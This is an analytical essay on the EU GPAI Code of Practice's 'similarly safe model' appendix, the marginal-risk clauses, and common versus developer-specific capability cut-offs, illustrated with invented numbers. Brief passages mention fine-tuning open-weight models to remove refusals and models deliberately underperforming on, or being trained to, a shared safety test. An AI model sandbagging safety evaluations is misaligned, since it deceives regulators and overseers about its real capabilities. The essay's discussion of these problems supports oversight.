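A rival's closed model will rarely qualify as a reference, because the developer needs sufficient visibility into it. A developer is assumed to have that visibility into its own models, but into another company's model only if it has all the information that a full assessment would need. That includes the model's parameters, which competitors keep secret. A developer could try to prove that it had sufficient visibility without them, but in the public product it would see only what the rival's filters let through. It might not even be able to confirm that the rival had completed its assessment, because the rival's full report goes to the AI Office and not to competitors.

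Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it to remove refusals, and test it in the same way as the new model. Such testing may still not be enough, because a full assessment also describes the training method and data, which many developers of open-weight models do not publish in detail.

An open-weight model released since July 2025 also needs a completed assessment and a report to the AI Office. DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories, so their recent models may have neither. Older open-weight models are exempt from this requirement and are probably the easiest references for an outsider to use. However, they are now far behind the frontier, so they can be used to clear only fairly weak models.

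The code also exempts a developer from the rules on protecting its model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model that anybody can download. The open-weight model does not have to be safe. Presumably, a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one that is free. But a specialised biology model could be worse at most things and still be worth stealing, so the comparison should cover each dangerous capability separately.

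### How developers compare models now

Anthropic already makes comparisons like those in Appendix 2, mostly between its own models. Its comparison of Claude Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 on automated AI research comes close to meeting the code's second condition. Its comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on chemical and biological risk is a weaker case, because Anthropic was less sure of its judgement of Mythos 5 than of its judgements of earlier models. OpenAI, by contrast, judged GPT-5.6 directly against its definition of Critical cyber capability.

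The rules address rivals' models mainly in "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer considers going further because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. Under Appendix 2, a safe reference model has to be acceptable, whereas a developer making a marginal-risk argument starts from a model that may not be and claims that another like it would add little danger. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office stressed that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

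Outsiders such as METR and MCNAIR review some of these judgements and can find weak arguments and missing evidence. External validation would mean predicting how many people will succeed with another developer's model and then counting how many do, which these reviews don't do.

No developer appears to have announced that it relies on Appendix 2, so it is unclear whether anyone has used it. METR (2025) released an example safety framework for anyone to copy, and it includes a section on similarly safe models, so METR at least expected developers to need one. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets another part of the code in detail, but the Commission does not appear to have issued similar guidance on Appendix 2.

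This silence is weak evidence that nobody does. Providers put the justification in their report to the AI Office, and they don't have to publish a summary of that report for a similarly safe model. The AI Office can ask for more information, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. The Commission could publish how many models hold the status, and for which risks, without revealing trade secrets.

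### One cut-off for everyone, or one for each developer

Appendix 2 compares two models without deciding what score is dangerous, so it avoids a larger dispute. Elsewhere the code leaves that decision to developers, who must each define and justify measurable risk tiers based on capability but don't have to choose the same tests or scores. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office therefore enforces rules using definitions that are hard to compare and over which it has little power.

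The strongest argument for a common cut-off is that developers have a conflict of interest. A company that sets its own cut-off decides how strict its rule will be, often using data nobody else has. Selective reporting alone would make the cut-off too lenient. Suppose a company runs three trials of one model, each with 60 people, and uses only the most favourable result. With the invented equation, its cut-off would be about 3.4 points too high on average, even if every trial was sound.

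A common cut-off removes that choice. Anyone can check a published score against it, competitors face the same rule, and a small company doesn't need to run a trial. It also prevents a company from claiming a more lenient limit on the grounds that its models belong to a special family.

Developers could still train on a common test or have their models underperform on it, and a single test would give them all the same target. Private questions would make this harder. Vanschoren gives the example of AILuminate, a set of safety tests that mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming.

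Supporters of separate cut-offs can reply that a shared score limit treats model families unequally if it permits more danger from some than from others. The invented example below uses three families whose intercepts differ by 0.5, and an acceptable risk of 20%.

| Family | Risk at a common cut-off of 70.2 | Cut-off at which its risk is 20% | Risk at a common cut-off of 63.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than average | 13% | 76.4 | 8% |
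| Average | 20% | 70.2 | 13% |
| More dangerous than average | 29% | 63.9 | 20% |

A single cut-off of 70.2 for all families lets the most dangerous family exceed the risk limit. Lowering it to 63.9 keeps that family within the limit, but then the safest family needs extra safeguards at a risk of only 8%. Hospitals have the same problem with Epic's sepsis predictor. Separate cut-offs for each family also give a developer a reason to find out how dangerous its models are, since good evidence of low risk can spare it unnecessary safeguards.

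This argument for separate cut-offs would be decisive if they were known accurately, but almost no trials exist that could establish them for AI. A developer-specific cut-off based on weak data might be less accurate than a common one, and it is easier to manipulate.

Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The taxonomy would not require developers to make particular choices. It would make it easier to see why two companies' thresholds differ, but not which threshold permits more danger.

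A better compromise is to set one acceptable level of risk for all model families and let the cut-off scores differ. A regulator could set a limit such as 20% success on a defined proxy task, along with a cautious default cut-off such as 63.9. A developer that wanted a higher cut-off for its family would have to prove that it is safe through a trial run by outsiders, registered in advance and reported in full. Other developers could use the default. A trial that found higher risk than expected would lower the family's cut-off.

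The code would need changes to support this. It lets developers express risk as a probability and an amount of damage, but also as a word such as "moderate", and two companies' versions of "moderate" can't be compared. Developers would also have to use the same proxy task and recruit people of similar skill.

The limit would also have to account for how many people use each model. If one in a million users attempts an attack, a product with 100 million users has 100 attackers and a product with one million has one. If each attacker has a 20% chance of success, the first product would lead to 20 successful attacks on average and the second to 0.2. Applying the same limit on total expected harm to both would therefore require a stricter cut-off for the more popular product, even if the two models were identical.
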